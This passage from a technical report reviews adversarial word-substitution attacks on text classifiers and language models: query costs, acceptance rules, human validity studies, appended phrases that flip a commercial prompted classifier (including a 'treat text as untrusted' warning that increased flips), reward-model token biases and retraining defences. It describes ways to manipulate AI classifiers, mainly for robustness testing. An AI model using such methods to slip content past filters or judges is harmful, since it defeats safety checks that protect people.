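| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

The first two methods go through the words once. Greedy search tries every substitute in every position, keeps the best edit and repeats the process on the edited text. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best versions each time. Particle swarm keeps 60 edited versions and mixes changes from the most successful into the others.

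When substitutes come from WordNet, ranking the words by deletion barely improves on a random order on these short reviews, and the ranking takes most of the extra queries. Particle swarm with WordNet uses seven times as many queries as beam search and does no better. Changing the source of substitutes has a larger effect, raising greedy search's success rate by 19 points. With a third source, embedding neighbours under strict limits, every method's success rate stayed between 17% and 22%. These results support the idea behind a word list, that the words an attack tries can matter more than the order in which it tries them.

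Ranking the words first saves more queries on long texts, because the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length in greedy search but only in proportion to length with a ranked list. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, greedy search used 3,668 queries and succeeded 93.2% of the time, while deletion order used 364 and succeeded 91.9% of the time. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranking the words for long texts and using beam search for short ones.

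Even ranking the words can take many queries in a long text, because each word needs its own query. Belde and colleagues reduce this number with Hybrid Select, which deletes whole segments first. In a 200-word review, it might delete each half in turn, continue with the half whose deletion weakens the prediction more, and repeat until the segment has no more than 20 words. It then deletes those words one at a time. This finds an important word in about 21 queries instead of 200, although it can miss one whose segment looked unimportant.

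The saving over a whole attack is much smaller, since trying replacements also takes queries. For distilBERT on long film reviews, ordinary word-by-word deletion averaged 425 queries, and a version that starts by deleting whole sentences cut this to 362, or by 15%. The paper illustrates its reported saving of up to 25.82% with a fall from 484 to 362, but 484 is the average for an earlier halving method. On short reviews, Hybrid Select reduced the average from 50 queries to 38.

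An attack with Hybrid Select takes 38 queries, far fewer than SP-Attack or CLARE, but it changes more of each review. Belde and colleagues found that it flipped 78% of the short reviews and changed 15% of the words in them, whereas CLARE flipped 100% and changed 7%. SP-Attack changes one word, or about 3% of a 32-word review. The query counts from Belde and colleagues leave out failed attacks, which can take the most queries. SP-Attack, for instance, tries all 1,600 candidates when none of them flips a review.

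Some recent attacks target systems that return only a label. Many of these start near the decision boundary, as the old spam attacks did. *PivotAttack* (2026) instead looks for the words that the current prediction depends on and changes them. It reports higher success rates and fewer queries than earlier label-only methods.

*SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that even successful query-based attacks need too many queries for real-world use. Its attack relies on transfer from other models instead. The ABP method is closer to a word list. According to *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), it uses prior knowledge to rank words by importance. One version needs no queries, and another uses the ranking to guide its search. Like SP-Attack, ABP learns about words once and reuses that knowledge on every text.

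### Failures that a list of 50 words misses

EUBA needs gradients, so an outside attacker would need help. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could calculate κ and leak the strongest words. The attacker could also build the list on a substitute model, but Xu and colleagues don't test whether the top 50 words for one classifier work on another.

Because κ is specific to one classifier and dataset, even a retrained version of the same classifier needs a new list. The old list is still useful as a quick check after retraining, but a lower success rate shows only that those 50 words now flip fewer decisions, and other words may have become more effective.

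Because κ doesn't take similarity into account, the list can include a word that often flips labels by wrecking the sentence and leave out one that flips slightly fewer but does less damage. Ranking words by the share of texts they flip with an acceptable edit would fix this, but it would require running the similarity model on each successful edit.

Finally, some texts flip only after several changes. In "The plot is dull and the acting is flat", replacing either adjective leaves the other in place. Against distilBERT, CLARE flipped 89.8% of the film reviews and SP-Attack flipped 73.2%. If both attacked the same reviews, CLARE flipped at least 16.6% of them that SP-Attack didn't. Some of these may need several changes, while others may flip with a single word that isn't on the list.

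Such cases are probably more common in long texts, which Xu and colleagues didn't test. Belde and colleagues attacked film reviews averaging 215 words by replacing words with WordNet synonyms. Word-by-word selection flipped the classifier's decision on 18% of the reviews with up to three changes, 56% with up to fifteen, and 99% with no limit. High-κ words might do better than synonyms.

A tester can try the list first and use CLARE only on the texts that don't flip. For BERT on MR, the list fails to flip 6.5% of the reviews. Even if CLARE needed twice its usual number of queries on these harder cases, the average would be about 660 queries per review, less than half of what CLARE needs alone. This average doesn't include the work of building the list.

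## When one word flips the label, is the classifier wrong?

A 1 in the flip matrix shows only that the label changed, and the new label may be correct. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the label, which is why Ebrahimi and colleagues say that word-swapping attacks need stricter rules than letter-swapping attacks. But the label should not change when "Linux" replaces "goal" in a football report.

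The difference depends on which label a reader would give the edited text. With two labels, there are four cases:

| | Readers keep the original label | Readers change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier keeps its label | correct, recorded as 0 | error, recorded as 0 |
| Classifier changes its label | error, recorded as 1 | correct, recorded as 1 |

So κ counts some correct answers as failures and misses some real failures. A classifier that labels every film review positive would have a perfect ρ of 100%, since no word can change its label.

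Most attacks check that an edit kept the meaning and assume that the correct label therefore stayed the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Putting the word "Linux" in a football report changes the meaning but leaves the correct topic label the same.

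### How the acceptance rule decides the result

When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to words, they allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out replacing very common words such as "the" and swapping one form of a word for another. Against a small neural network trained on SST film reviews, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the reviews the network had classified correctly. In one, a reviewer mocks a film by calling "Enigma" a good name for it, and changing "good" to "terrific" makes the network mislabel the review.

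Xu and colleagues also used a limit of 0.8 but applied it to whole sentences. SP-Attack succeeded on at least 73% of texts in their main experiments. The classifiers differ too, so the gap between 2% and 73% doesn't measure the effect of the rule alone.

Morris and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They kept TextFooler's search method and changed only the limits on its edits, raising the minimum similarity to 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences and rejecting edits that introduced grammatical errors. They then removed one limit at a time. The table gives the attack's success rates against BERT.

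| Dataset | Original TextFooler | All stricter limits | Without the word limit | Without the sentence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |

The word limit blocks the most attacks. On IMDB, removing it brought the success rate back to its original level, even though the strict sentence limit stayed in place. SP-Attack has no word limit, so its high success rate is partly due to a lenient rule. But a word limit would also reject every replacement of a football term with "Linux", the kind of flip that most clearly exposes a fault.

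### Why one decisive word barely changes the sentence score

A simple model shows why a sentence limit of 0.8 rejects so little. Suppose an encoder represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, and that all the words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. If we replace one of n words with an unrelated word, the old and new sentences still share n − 1 words, so

cosine similarity = (n − 1)/n

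For a 20-word review this is 0.95, and for a 43-word news story it is 0.98. Any single-word swap in a sentence of more than five words would pass a limit of 0.8. The Universal Sentence Encoder is more complicated but has a similar weakness.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took AG stories that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed, using six kinds of replacement, including synonyms, antonyms and random words. The encoder's similarity scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms, and even random common words left the average score at roughly 0.80 or higher. The scores for different kinds of replacement overlapped so much that no threshold could separate valid swaps from invalid ones. They found similar behaviour in other encoders and pointed out that most encoders never learn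 to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

Comparing the two words directly works better for antonyms. Chiang and Lee tested how well similarity in counter-fitted embeddings separates a true synonym from other words, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The score was 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms of the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". A word check would therefore catch a swap of "good" for "bad", which the sentence check can miss.

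Grammar checkers also miss errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, the popular checker LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

### What readers thought of SP-Attack's sentences

Xu and colleagues also had crowd workers judge the edited texts. For each of AG and MR, they picked 100 texts on which TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all succeeded. Two workers scored each edited version from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original and for fluency. They also saw each edited sentence with a label and chose "agree", "not sure" or "disagree".

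| Dataset | Attack | Similarity | Fluency | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | TextFooler | 3.40 | 3.41 | 80% |
| AG | CLARE | 3.37 | 3.33 | 82% |
| AG | SP-Attack | 3.47 | 3.39 | 87% |
| MR | TextFooler | 3.93 | 3.47 | 69% |
| MR | CLARE | 3.96 | 3.41 | 83% |
| MR | SP-Attack | 4.02 | 3.48 | 93% |

The last column is the share of all answers that were "agree". If SP-Attack's rates held for every text it flipped, its success rate against BERT would fall from 82.7% to about 72% on AG and from 93.5% to about 87% on MR. BERT's weakness to single-word changes would still be severe.

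That calculation probably makes the attack look better than it is, because the researchers left out every text that TextFooler failed to flip, about 35% of the AG stories and 28% of the film reviews. The remaining texts are relatively easy to flip, so SP-Attack probably had more successful edits to choose from and could output a better one. On a harder text, it may have to use the only word that works. But some easily flipped texts may also be ambiguous to people, which would lower the scores for all three attacks. Rating a random sample of each attack's successes would settle the question.

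The sample is also small. If we count each text once, a result of 87% on 100 texts has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. SP-Attack's five-point lead over CLARE on AG could easily be due to chance, but its 24-point lead over TextFooler on MR is unlikely to be.

The two workers gave the same answer about the label for 83.3% of sentences on AG and 79.0% on MR. (These figures must combine the 300 sentences from all three attacks, since 83.3% of 100 isn't a whole number.) Much of this agreement could be chance, because when more than 80% of answers are "agree", two workers answering independently would match about 70% of the time. For the similarity and fluency scores, exact agreement was between 28% and 42%.

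The workers didn't rate the unedited sentences, so we don't know how many labels they would have accepted without any attack. As a rough guide, when Ebrahimi and colleagues asked people to label AG stories before and after HotFlip changed some letters, median accuracy was 87.49% on clean stories and 85.71% on altered ones. SP-Attack's 87% might therefore be close to the best possible score. But its workers judged a label they were shown, which is easier than choosing a topic, and seeing the label may have encouraged them to agree.

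The ratings also cover only the sentences SP-Attack chose to output after comparing up to 50 successful edits, so they don't show how many of the flips behind κ are valid. This matters most on MR, where adding a strong word such as "never" can turn praise into criticism. A tester could take a random sample of a word's flips, ask readers to label them, and multiply κ by the share they gave the original label. If readers gave the original label to 90% of the flips for "Linux", its κ would fall from 49% to a valid κ of 44%. For a word like "never", the correction could be much larger and might change the ranking.

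### Studies that found most edits invalid

Researchers who introduce attacks have usually reported that their edits don't change how people label the text. Jin and colleagues say TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the labels people assign. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an attack based on a genetic algorithm and found in a human study that readers considered the edited texts similar to the originals and labelled them correctly.

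Morris and colleagues retested both attacks and got a different result. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4 for the meaning to count as preserved. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. One of TextFooler's edits turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake.

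Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this wording inflates the scores, because people may call two texts similar when they differ by only a few words, whatever those words are. This objection is especially relevant to single-word edits and to the similarity scores for SP-Attack, but less relevant to the question about labels.

With the stricter limits, average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Some flips survived, including a clear error in which BERT changed a review's label from negative to positive when one added letter turned "Skip the film" into "Skip the films".

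Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further and concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They studied TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack, which, like BAE, takes its replacements from BERT. For each attack, five workers rated each of 100 word changes in context on a scale from 1 to 7. A change counted as valid if its average score was above 5, the score for "somewhat agree".

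| Attack | Valid word changes |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% |
| PWWS | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% |
| BAE | 3% |

An attack often changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every change is. If q is the share of valid changes and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, they estimate

share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so this gives 24% for an attack with one change, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. The headline figure of 96% to 99% therefore comes largely from attacks with many changes. The same ratings imply that 76% to 97% of one-word attacks are invalid.

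The formula also assumes that the validity of one change doesn't depend on the others. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, partly because readers may reject a text with many changes even if each would be acceptable alone. But it could also make the estimate too low. Suppose 48% of changes are valid in half of all texts and none are valid in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid, twice the estimate.

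Even a 76% invalid rate is far above the 7% to 13% of answers that didn't confirm the label in the SP-Attack study. Much of the gap could come from the questions. Putting "Linux" in a football report changes the meaning but not the topic, so it fails only if workers are asked about meaning. The attacks and datasets also differ, as does the way workers approach the task. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers said that swapping "good" for "bad" preserved the meaning. The researchers had to add an example and stress that they weren't asking whether both words fit the context.

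The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), asked 378 people to label a mixture of original and edited reviews from three sentiment datasets, with edits from nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the edited texts, so the edits account for about 17 points of error. They suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of the edited texts and 21.43% of the originals.

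TextFooler's texts kept their label 85.9% of the time, but CLARE's and BAE's only 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The SP-Attack study found the opposite order, with CLARE preserving 83% of film review labels and TextFooler 69%. Each attack received around 200 ratings in both studies, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Dyrmishi and colleagues included equal numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts and used each attack's default limits, whereas Xu and colleagues required a sentence similarity of 0.8 and chose texts that all three attacks had flipped. The label preservation rate evidently depends on the test's design as well as on the attack.

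Dyrmishi and colleagues found that changing fewer words made texts less suspicious, but the number of changes did not correlate with whether readers kept the original label. A one-word edit is therefore harder to notice but no more likely to preserve the label. An earlier evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), likewise found that most attacks fooled their target classifiers but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the label properly.

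### When an unnatural sentence still matters

An attacker doesn't always need good prose. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing an illegal PDF. The readers know the uploader altered the text and don't care, as long as they can understand it. Similarly, a spammer only needs readers to understand the advertisement, and a hateful post is still hateful with "love" added to the end. A rule that rejects clumsy sentences would hide the classifier's weakness to these attacks.

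Other attackers do need to convince people. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news fails if readers find it absurd, and that a phishing email in strange English may make its targets suspicious. They conclude that the right test depends on who will read the text and what the attacker wants. Every attack must preserve the part that makes the text harmful. If changing a word removes the insult from a hateful post, a filter is correct to let it through.

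A company checking its own chatbot is more often at risk from accidents than from attacks. The bank in Chandler's article needs to know whether its classifier will miss financial advice in sentences the chatbot might write. The bank learns little about how often that will happen from a flip that requires "Linux" in the middle of a sentence about savings accounts, so the sentence's fluency matters even though nobody is trying to hide anything.

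For diagnosis, an unlikely sentence can be useful. The "Linux" test in a football report shows how much weight the classifier gives to the word outside its usual context. The correct label still has to be clear. If an edit leaves a short review meaningless, there is no correct label to compare the prediction with, so the flip shows only that the prediction changed.

The words an attack chooses can also affect how we interpret a flip. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's replacement words on AG had appeared a median of 18 times in the training data, compared with 736 for the words they replaced. About 25% of the new words were most frequent in the story's true topic, compared with 67% of the originals. Hauser and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks often bring in words typical of another label, but with four topics, we would expect 25% from words chosen at random. TextFooler's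 figures fit a classifier confused by rare words at least as well as one misled by words from the wrong topic, though "Linux" looks more like the second case.

### Can a language model judge whether the meaning is the same?

Chandler describes a third check, besides encoders and people, in which a large language model compares the original sentence with the edited one. If the model judges that they mean the same thing but the classifier labels them differently, the edited sentence counts as adversarial. This would be far cheaper than paying readers, and a model that processes both sentences together could detect a difference that comparing two separate sentence vectors would miss.

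Chandler's August 2025 article gives no error rate for such a judge, and the preprint doesn't include such a judge. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues say that typically only a human can verify whether an edited sentence is a legitimate adversarial example. Using language models as judges is therefore plausible but unproven for this task.

A good score on a general test of similarity wouldn't be enough. Morris and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark, but that such encoders score antonyms much like synonyms when only a few words change. Chiang and Lee recommend testing any automatic check on the unusual sentences that attacks produce. Testing a language model this way would take many pairs of sentences that differ by one word, labeled by several readers. Hauser and colleagues used a small version of this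 test to screen their human workers, who had to accept "sofa" for "couch" and reject "help" for "hindrance".

The judge's reliability also depends on what share of the edits it receives are valid. Suppose it accepts 95% of valid edits and 20% of invalid ones.

| Valid edits before the check | Valid edits among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 87% | 97% |
| 24% | 60% |

The first row uses the label preservation rate for SP-Attack on AG, and the second uses the rate Hauser and colleagues reported for TextFooler's word changes. The same judge would produce a nearly clean set in one case and a set with 40% false examples in the other. Searching harder for flips can make this worse, because an attack that tries thousands of edits will find the ones the judge wrongly accepts.

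The question given to the judge also affects which errors are found. If the judge is asked whether the original and edited sentences mean the same thing, it would reject an edit that puts "Linux" in a football report, which would hide a real error. It would accept the edit if asked whether the text is still a sports story. But that is the classifier's own task, so a judge with the same weakness for certain words could make the same mistake and reject the examples a tester is looking for. A tester can estimate how often this happens by having people label a random sample of the rejected edits as well as the accepted ones.

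## Can single words flip large language models too?

Xu and colleagues measured exact κ values only for BERT-base. The other classifiers in their experiments, distilBERT and RoBERTa, are about the same size or smaller. The experiments didn't include any of the much larger models behind today's chatbots, so we can't infer from the results whether "Linux" would have a similar effect on them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that a single word can change the output of models with billions of parameters. But the researchers edited different things and counted different outcomes, so their percentages aren't values of κ for larger models. How the model is used also matters. A developer can turn a large language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it on labelled examples, as with BERT, or by describing the task in a prompt. A reward model produces a score instead of a label, and a reasoning model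 writes free text that ends in an answer.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned large language model is the easiest to compare with BERT because it has a fixed task and fixed labels. The definition of κ applies to it unchanged, but measuring κ exactly would take far more computation. The computation per word of text grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about 73 times as many as BERT-base. The exhaustive count on AG took 197 hours for BERT and would take about 14,000 hours, more than a year and a half, for the larger model on equally fast hardware.

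EUBA would require less computation, but most generative models have no mask token in their vocabulary because they are trained to predict the next word rather than hidden ones. A tester would have to use the less effective version of EUBA that works without a mask.

Larger fine-tuned models may be less fragile. Among the test-oracle models, the one with 7 billion parameters withstood far more token replacements than the one about the size of BERT. This evidence is limited because the two models differ in more than size and the replacements didn't introduce a powerful new word.

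### A prompted classifier

The developer defines a prompted classifier's task by writing a question, so the same model can sort news stories, patents and court decisions without retraining. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev is a "typed decision model", which receives a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, then returns a probability for each answer without writing any text.

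The main tests used nine public datasets, each with its own yes-or-no question, such as whether a news text is about sports. For every test document, the correct answer was "yes", and Jev gave that answer a probability of at least 80%. Liu and colleagues then added a phrase of 10 to 27 tokens to the end of each document, using the same phrase throughout a dataset but a different one for each dataset. They banned words that named the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same. Because Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, Liu and colleagues ran each edited document ten times and counted a flip if most runs gave the wrong answer.

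The phrases flipped 122 of 264 documents (46%), and an earlier run with the same phrases and documents flipped 114. Most of the phrases resemble a second question that asks whether the negative answer is right. To find out which parts mattered, Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing or changing one part at a time. The "label word" in the table is the word for the negative answer, "no" or "false". The totals differ because some phrases don't contain every part.

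| Text added to the document | Documents flipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full phrase | 122 of 264 | 46% |
| Phrase without the word "question" | 8 of 180 | 4% |
| Phrase with the label word reversed, such as "no" to "yes" | 8 of 240 | 3% |
| Phrase without the label word | 0 of 240 | 0% |
| Label word alone | 0 of 240 | 0% |
| Phrase with its tokens in random order | 0 of 264 | 0% |
| Nothing | 0 of 264 | 0% |

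Eight of the nine phrases contain a label word, and none of the eight works without it, but the label word alone flips nothing. The word "question" is almost as important. On the six datasets whose phrases contain it, the full phrases flipped 98 of 180 documents (54%). With "question" deleted, they flipped only eight, all on the same dataset.

The phrase for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, is an exception. It contains neither a label word nor "question", yet it flipped 11 of 24 documents. The ablation shows that the order of its tokens matters, but it doesn't show which words matter.

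A filter that adds up word weights would give a shuffled phrase the same total as the original, so Jev must combine the words differently. It doesn't seem to be following them as instructions either, since direct requests for the wrong answer flipped none of 10,240 decisions in a separate test on emails. Liu and colleagues conclude that the phrases work as surface patterns, with particular words in a particular order pushing the answer towards "no".

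Wording outside the document can complete the pattern. Liu and colleagues repeated the test after adding a warning to the developer's question. The warning told Jev to treat the text as untrusted and not to follow instructions inside it. The total number of flips rose from 122 to 155. On four datasets it fell from 42 to 7, but on the other five nearly every document flipped. The warning contains the words "question" and "label". On three of those five datasets, phrases without the word "question" flipped no documents before the warning was added and 76 of 90 afterwards.

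Whether the phrases flip a decision also depends on the answer format. On the same five datasets, they flipped none of 150 documents when Jev had to choose between named options instead of judging whether a statement was true. A κ score for a prompted classifier would therefore have to be measured again whenever the model, prompt or answer format changed.

Some effects carry over between tasks. One phrase flipped at least 90% of the documents in five datasets with different questions, but the average flip rate over all 72 pairings of a phrase with another dataset was only 18%. Unlike a topical word such as "Linux", a phrase about whether an answer is correct can be relevant to any question. Liu and colleagues also review earlier work in which small additions to a text changed the verdicts of automated judges and safety filters.

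### How Jev compares with BERT

AG news stories appear in the experiments on both models:

| Classifier | Edit to an AG story | Share flipped |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | One of 50 high-κ words replaces any word | 82.7% |
| BERT | "Linux" replaces any word | 49% |
| Jev | 15-token phrase at the end | 10% |
| Jev | Label word alone at the end | 0% |

Jev looks much more robust here, but the tests differ in ways that favour it. "Linux" counts as a success if it flips the label in any of about 43 positions, whereas Liu and colleagues put their text only at the end. Replacement also removes a word that may have supported the correct label. The BERT test included borderline stories, while the Jev test used only stories that Jev initially classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The 10% figure comes from three flips in 30 stories, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

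The label word also probably isn't the strongest single word. BERT's strongest words on AG mostly concern technology, and Liu and colleagues didn't test any such word on its own. Their result rules out a large effect for "no" or "false" at the end of these documents, but it doesn't show whether "Linux" could make Jev classify a sports story as technology news.

Someone could test that cheaply. Replacing each word in 1,000 stories of 43 words with "Linux", one at a time, takes 43,000 queries. At the speed and price Liu and colleagues report for their email tests, this would take about 40 minutes and cost a little over $2. A full ranking would still be impractical, because testing 20,000 words would take 20,000 times as long.

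### Every token as a complete answer

Developers use reward models to train chatbots. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and produces one number, with a higher number meaning a better response. It learns from pairs of responses for which people have said which they prefer. Training usually assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

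where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of about 73%.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten openly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the complete response. The models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters and were built on either Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or Gemma 2, which has about 256,000.

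Like the exhaustive measurement of κ, this scores every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. It is feasible because a one-token response has only one position to fill. Scoring all 128,000 tokens for one prompt takes one run each, about a seventh of the runs an exhaustive search needs for one AG story.

However, a token's score measures how strongly the model favors it as an answer, whereas κ measures how often a word flips a decision about a text containing many other words. "Love" may be an excellent answer to this prompt but have little effect in the middle of a paragraph about tax law. The prompt also has no correct label for a word to flip.

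A closer equivalent of κ would start with pairs of longer responses that the reward model ranks correctly. A tester would put the same word in each position of the better response in turn, then calculate the share of pairs in which at least one position makes that response score below the other. If the better response leads by 0.6 points, the word must lower its score by more than 0.6. The tester could choose words from Christian and colleagues' ranking, but the ranking doesn't show how many pairs each word would flip.

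The rankings do differ greatly between models. One developer's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the same developer's 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave high scores to "freedom" and "opportunity". The Llama model scored "freedom" at 3.36 and "love" at 2.28, which would imply a 75% preference for "freedom" under the formula above. The lowest-scoring entries were mostly slurs and words about violence in the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama model.

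Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think these words probably appear too often in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. This would be similar to how annotators' habits gave "nobody" its influence on classifiers' decisions in SNLI. A reward model that learned such a link could pass it on to the chatbots it helps to train.

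Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which Christian and colleagues describe as a bias. The evidence for a general preference for common words is stronger when the prompt asks for the "worst" thing ever than when it asks for the "best". For "best", the relationship was statistically significant in all ten models, but in only two after controlling for how positive each word is. For "worst", the same control raised the number from seven models to eight.

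These two prompts differ by a single word, and changing "best" to "worst" moved the higher scores from positive words to negative ones, as it should. But the two sets of scores weren't exact opposites. Many tokens scored poorly as answers to both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored fairly well on both.

### Words that steer reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an unimportant word in the prompt can redirect those steps. It uses four models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

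Their method starts with the model's ordinary response to a problem. It then deletes each prompt word in turn and measures how much the probability of that same response changes. If L is the average log probability of the response's tokens, the influence of word k is

Δ_k = |L(prompt without word k) − L(full prompt)|

Next, the method goes through the words from most to least influential, asking the model whether the response depends on each one. At the first "no", it stops, suppresses that word, and generates a new response.

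Suppression leaves the word in the prompt but sets its stored key and value vectors to zero. The keys help determine how strongly later tokens attend to the word, and the values carry the information those tokens get from it. Some of the word's influence may remain, because the stored vectors of later words in the prompt already contain information from it.

On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, changed its final answer in 23.0% of the responses where the researchers suppressed a word. In 13.5% a wrong answer became right, and in 4.6% a right answer became wrong. The remaining 4.9% must have gone from one wrong answer to another. (Overall accuracy also rose by 8.9 points, the difference between 13.5 and 4.6. Since 7.9% of the problems had no suppressed word, the percentages may actually refer to all problems.)

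κ counts only texts that the model originally gets right, so 4.6% is the more relevant figure. Qwen originally solved 72.3% of the problems. If the responses with a suppressed word had the same accuracy, about 6% of the right answers became wrong, while about two thirds of the wrong answers changed. Most of the 23.0% therefore comes from answers that a κ measurement would leave out.

The choice of word makes a large difference to accuracy on GSM8K:

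| Suppressed word | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential word of any kind | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Most influential word judged irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Another word judged irrelevant, at random | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Least influential word judged irrelevant | 74.5% | 86.1% |

Suppressing the most influential word of any kind lowered Qwen's accuracy by 28.1 points, so at least 39% of its right answers must have become wrong. Jiang and colleagues think this word was often a number the solution needed. If a problem says that Tom has 3 apples and the model loses access to the "3", a wrong answer doesn't show that the model depends irrationally on one word.

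The words judged irrelevant are a better test, but the judgment isn't neutral because the model's instructions described common words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler. Most of the suppressed words were connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations, and a negation can easily matter to a problem. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try less leading instructions.

Some answers might also change after any small disturbance. Suppressing a random irrelevant word raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 8.9 for the most influential one, so ranking by influence does help. But the researchers report the share of changed answers only for their main method. Without the same figure for random words, we can't tell how much of the 23.0% depends on which word is suppressed.

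The effect is also much smaller for other models. The method found a word to suppress in 92.1% of the problems for Qwen-3.5-4B but in only 15.9% for Gemma-3-12B, whose accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Over five sets of problems, accuracy rose by an average of 3.9 points for the smallest model and 1.1 to 1.5 points for the other three.

These experiments test words already in the prompt and choose a different one for each problem. They are closer to TextFooler's deletion test than to κ, and they don't identify a word that changes the answers to many problems.

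### Can a model tell which words matter?

Jiang and colleagues also deleted single words from the model's own reasoning and checked whether the most likely next word changed. In one example, deleting "and" changed it from "complete" to "significant". Such a flip is easier to cause than a label change. "Complete" had a probability of 14.4% before the deletion, whereas the winning label in a two-label classifier always has at least 50%.

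For each deletion that changed the next word, the researchers asked the same model whether the deletion would change it. The Qwen models wrongly answered "no" for 31.3% to 79.7% of the deleted words, depending on the model and the dataset, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. These figures leave out deletions that had no effect, so a model that always answered "yes" would have an error rate of 0%. The Gemma models' lower rates may therefore reflect a greater tendency to answer "yes" rather than better predictions of their own behaviour.

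Chandler quotes the idea of using large language models "to understand the power of a single word" in a text classifier. But a model that often misidentifies which words affect its own output may do the same for another model's, although Jiang and colleagues didn't test that.

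## Does retraining on powerful words make a classifier robust?

Retraining can make a classifier's decisions much harder to flip, but it rarely makes the classifier safe. Xu and colleagues' retraining method, SP-Defense, cut the success rate of SP-Attack against BERT on AG news stories from 82.7% to 33.7%. Changing one word could still flip the retrained classifier's decision on a third of the stories it got right, and the share was higher on most other datasets.

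### How SP-Defense edits the training sentences

SP-Defense takes a classifier that has finished its ordinary training and trains it for another 20,000 batches. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update, and the original training used 32 sentences per batch. In half of each batch, SP-Defense replaces one word of every sentence with the substitution that a gradient estimate marks as most harmful. It treats the other half in one of three ways, chosen at random. If those three are equally likely, a business story could appear as follows:

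| Treatment | Share of sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful word by gradient | 1/2 | Quarterly Linux fell |
| No change | about 1/6 | Quarterly profits fell |
| Random word in a random position | about 1/6 | Quarterly profits gently |
| Word linked to another label, in a random position | about 1/6 | Striker profits fell |

The label remains "business" each time, so the classifier learns that one stray word shouldn't change the topic. The words in the last row come from T(y), the set of words that are much more frequent under other labels. They are there because the gradient and random edits never produce words outside the classifier's vocabulary, which some attacks use.

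SP-Defense finds the most harmful word using the version of EUBA's estimate without the mask, which needs one forward and one backward pass per sentence instead of one pair per position. Editing 16 stories in each of 20,000 batches takes 320,000 pairs of passes, whereas masking would take about 13.8 million for stories of 43 words. SP-Defense also skips EUBA's checks and uses the top candidate whether or not it flips the label. A bad guess does little harm because it still serves as a random edit.

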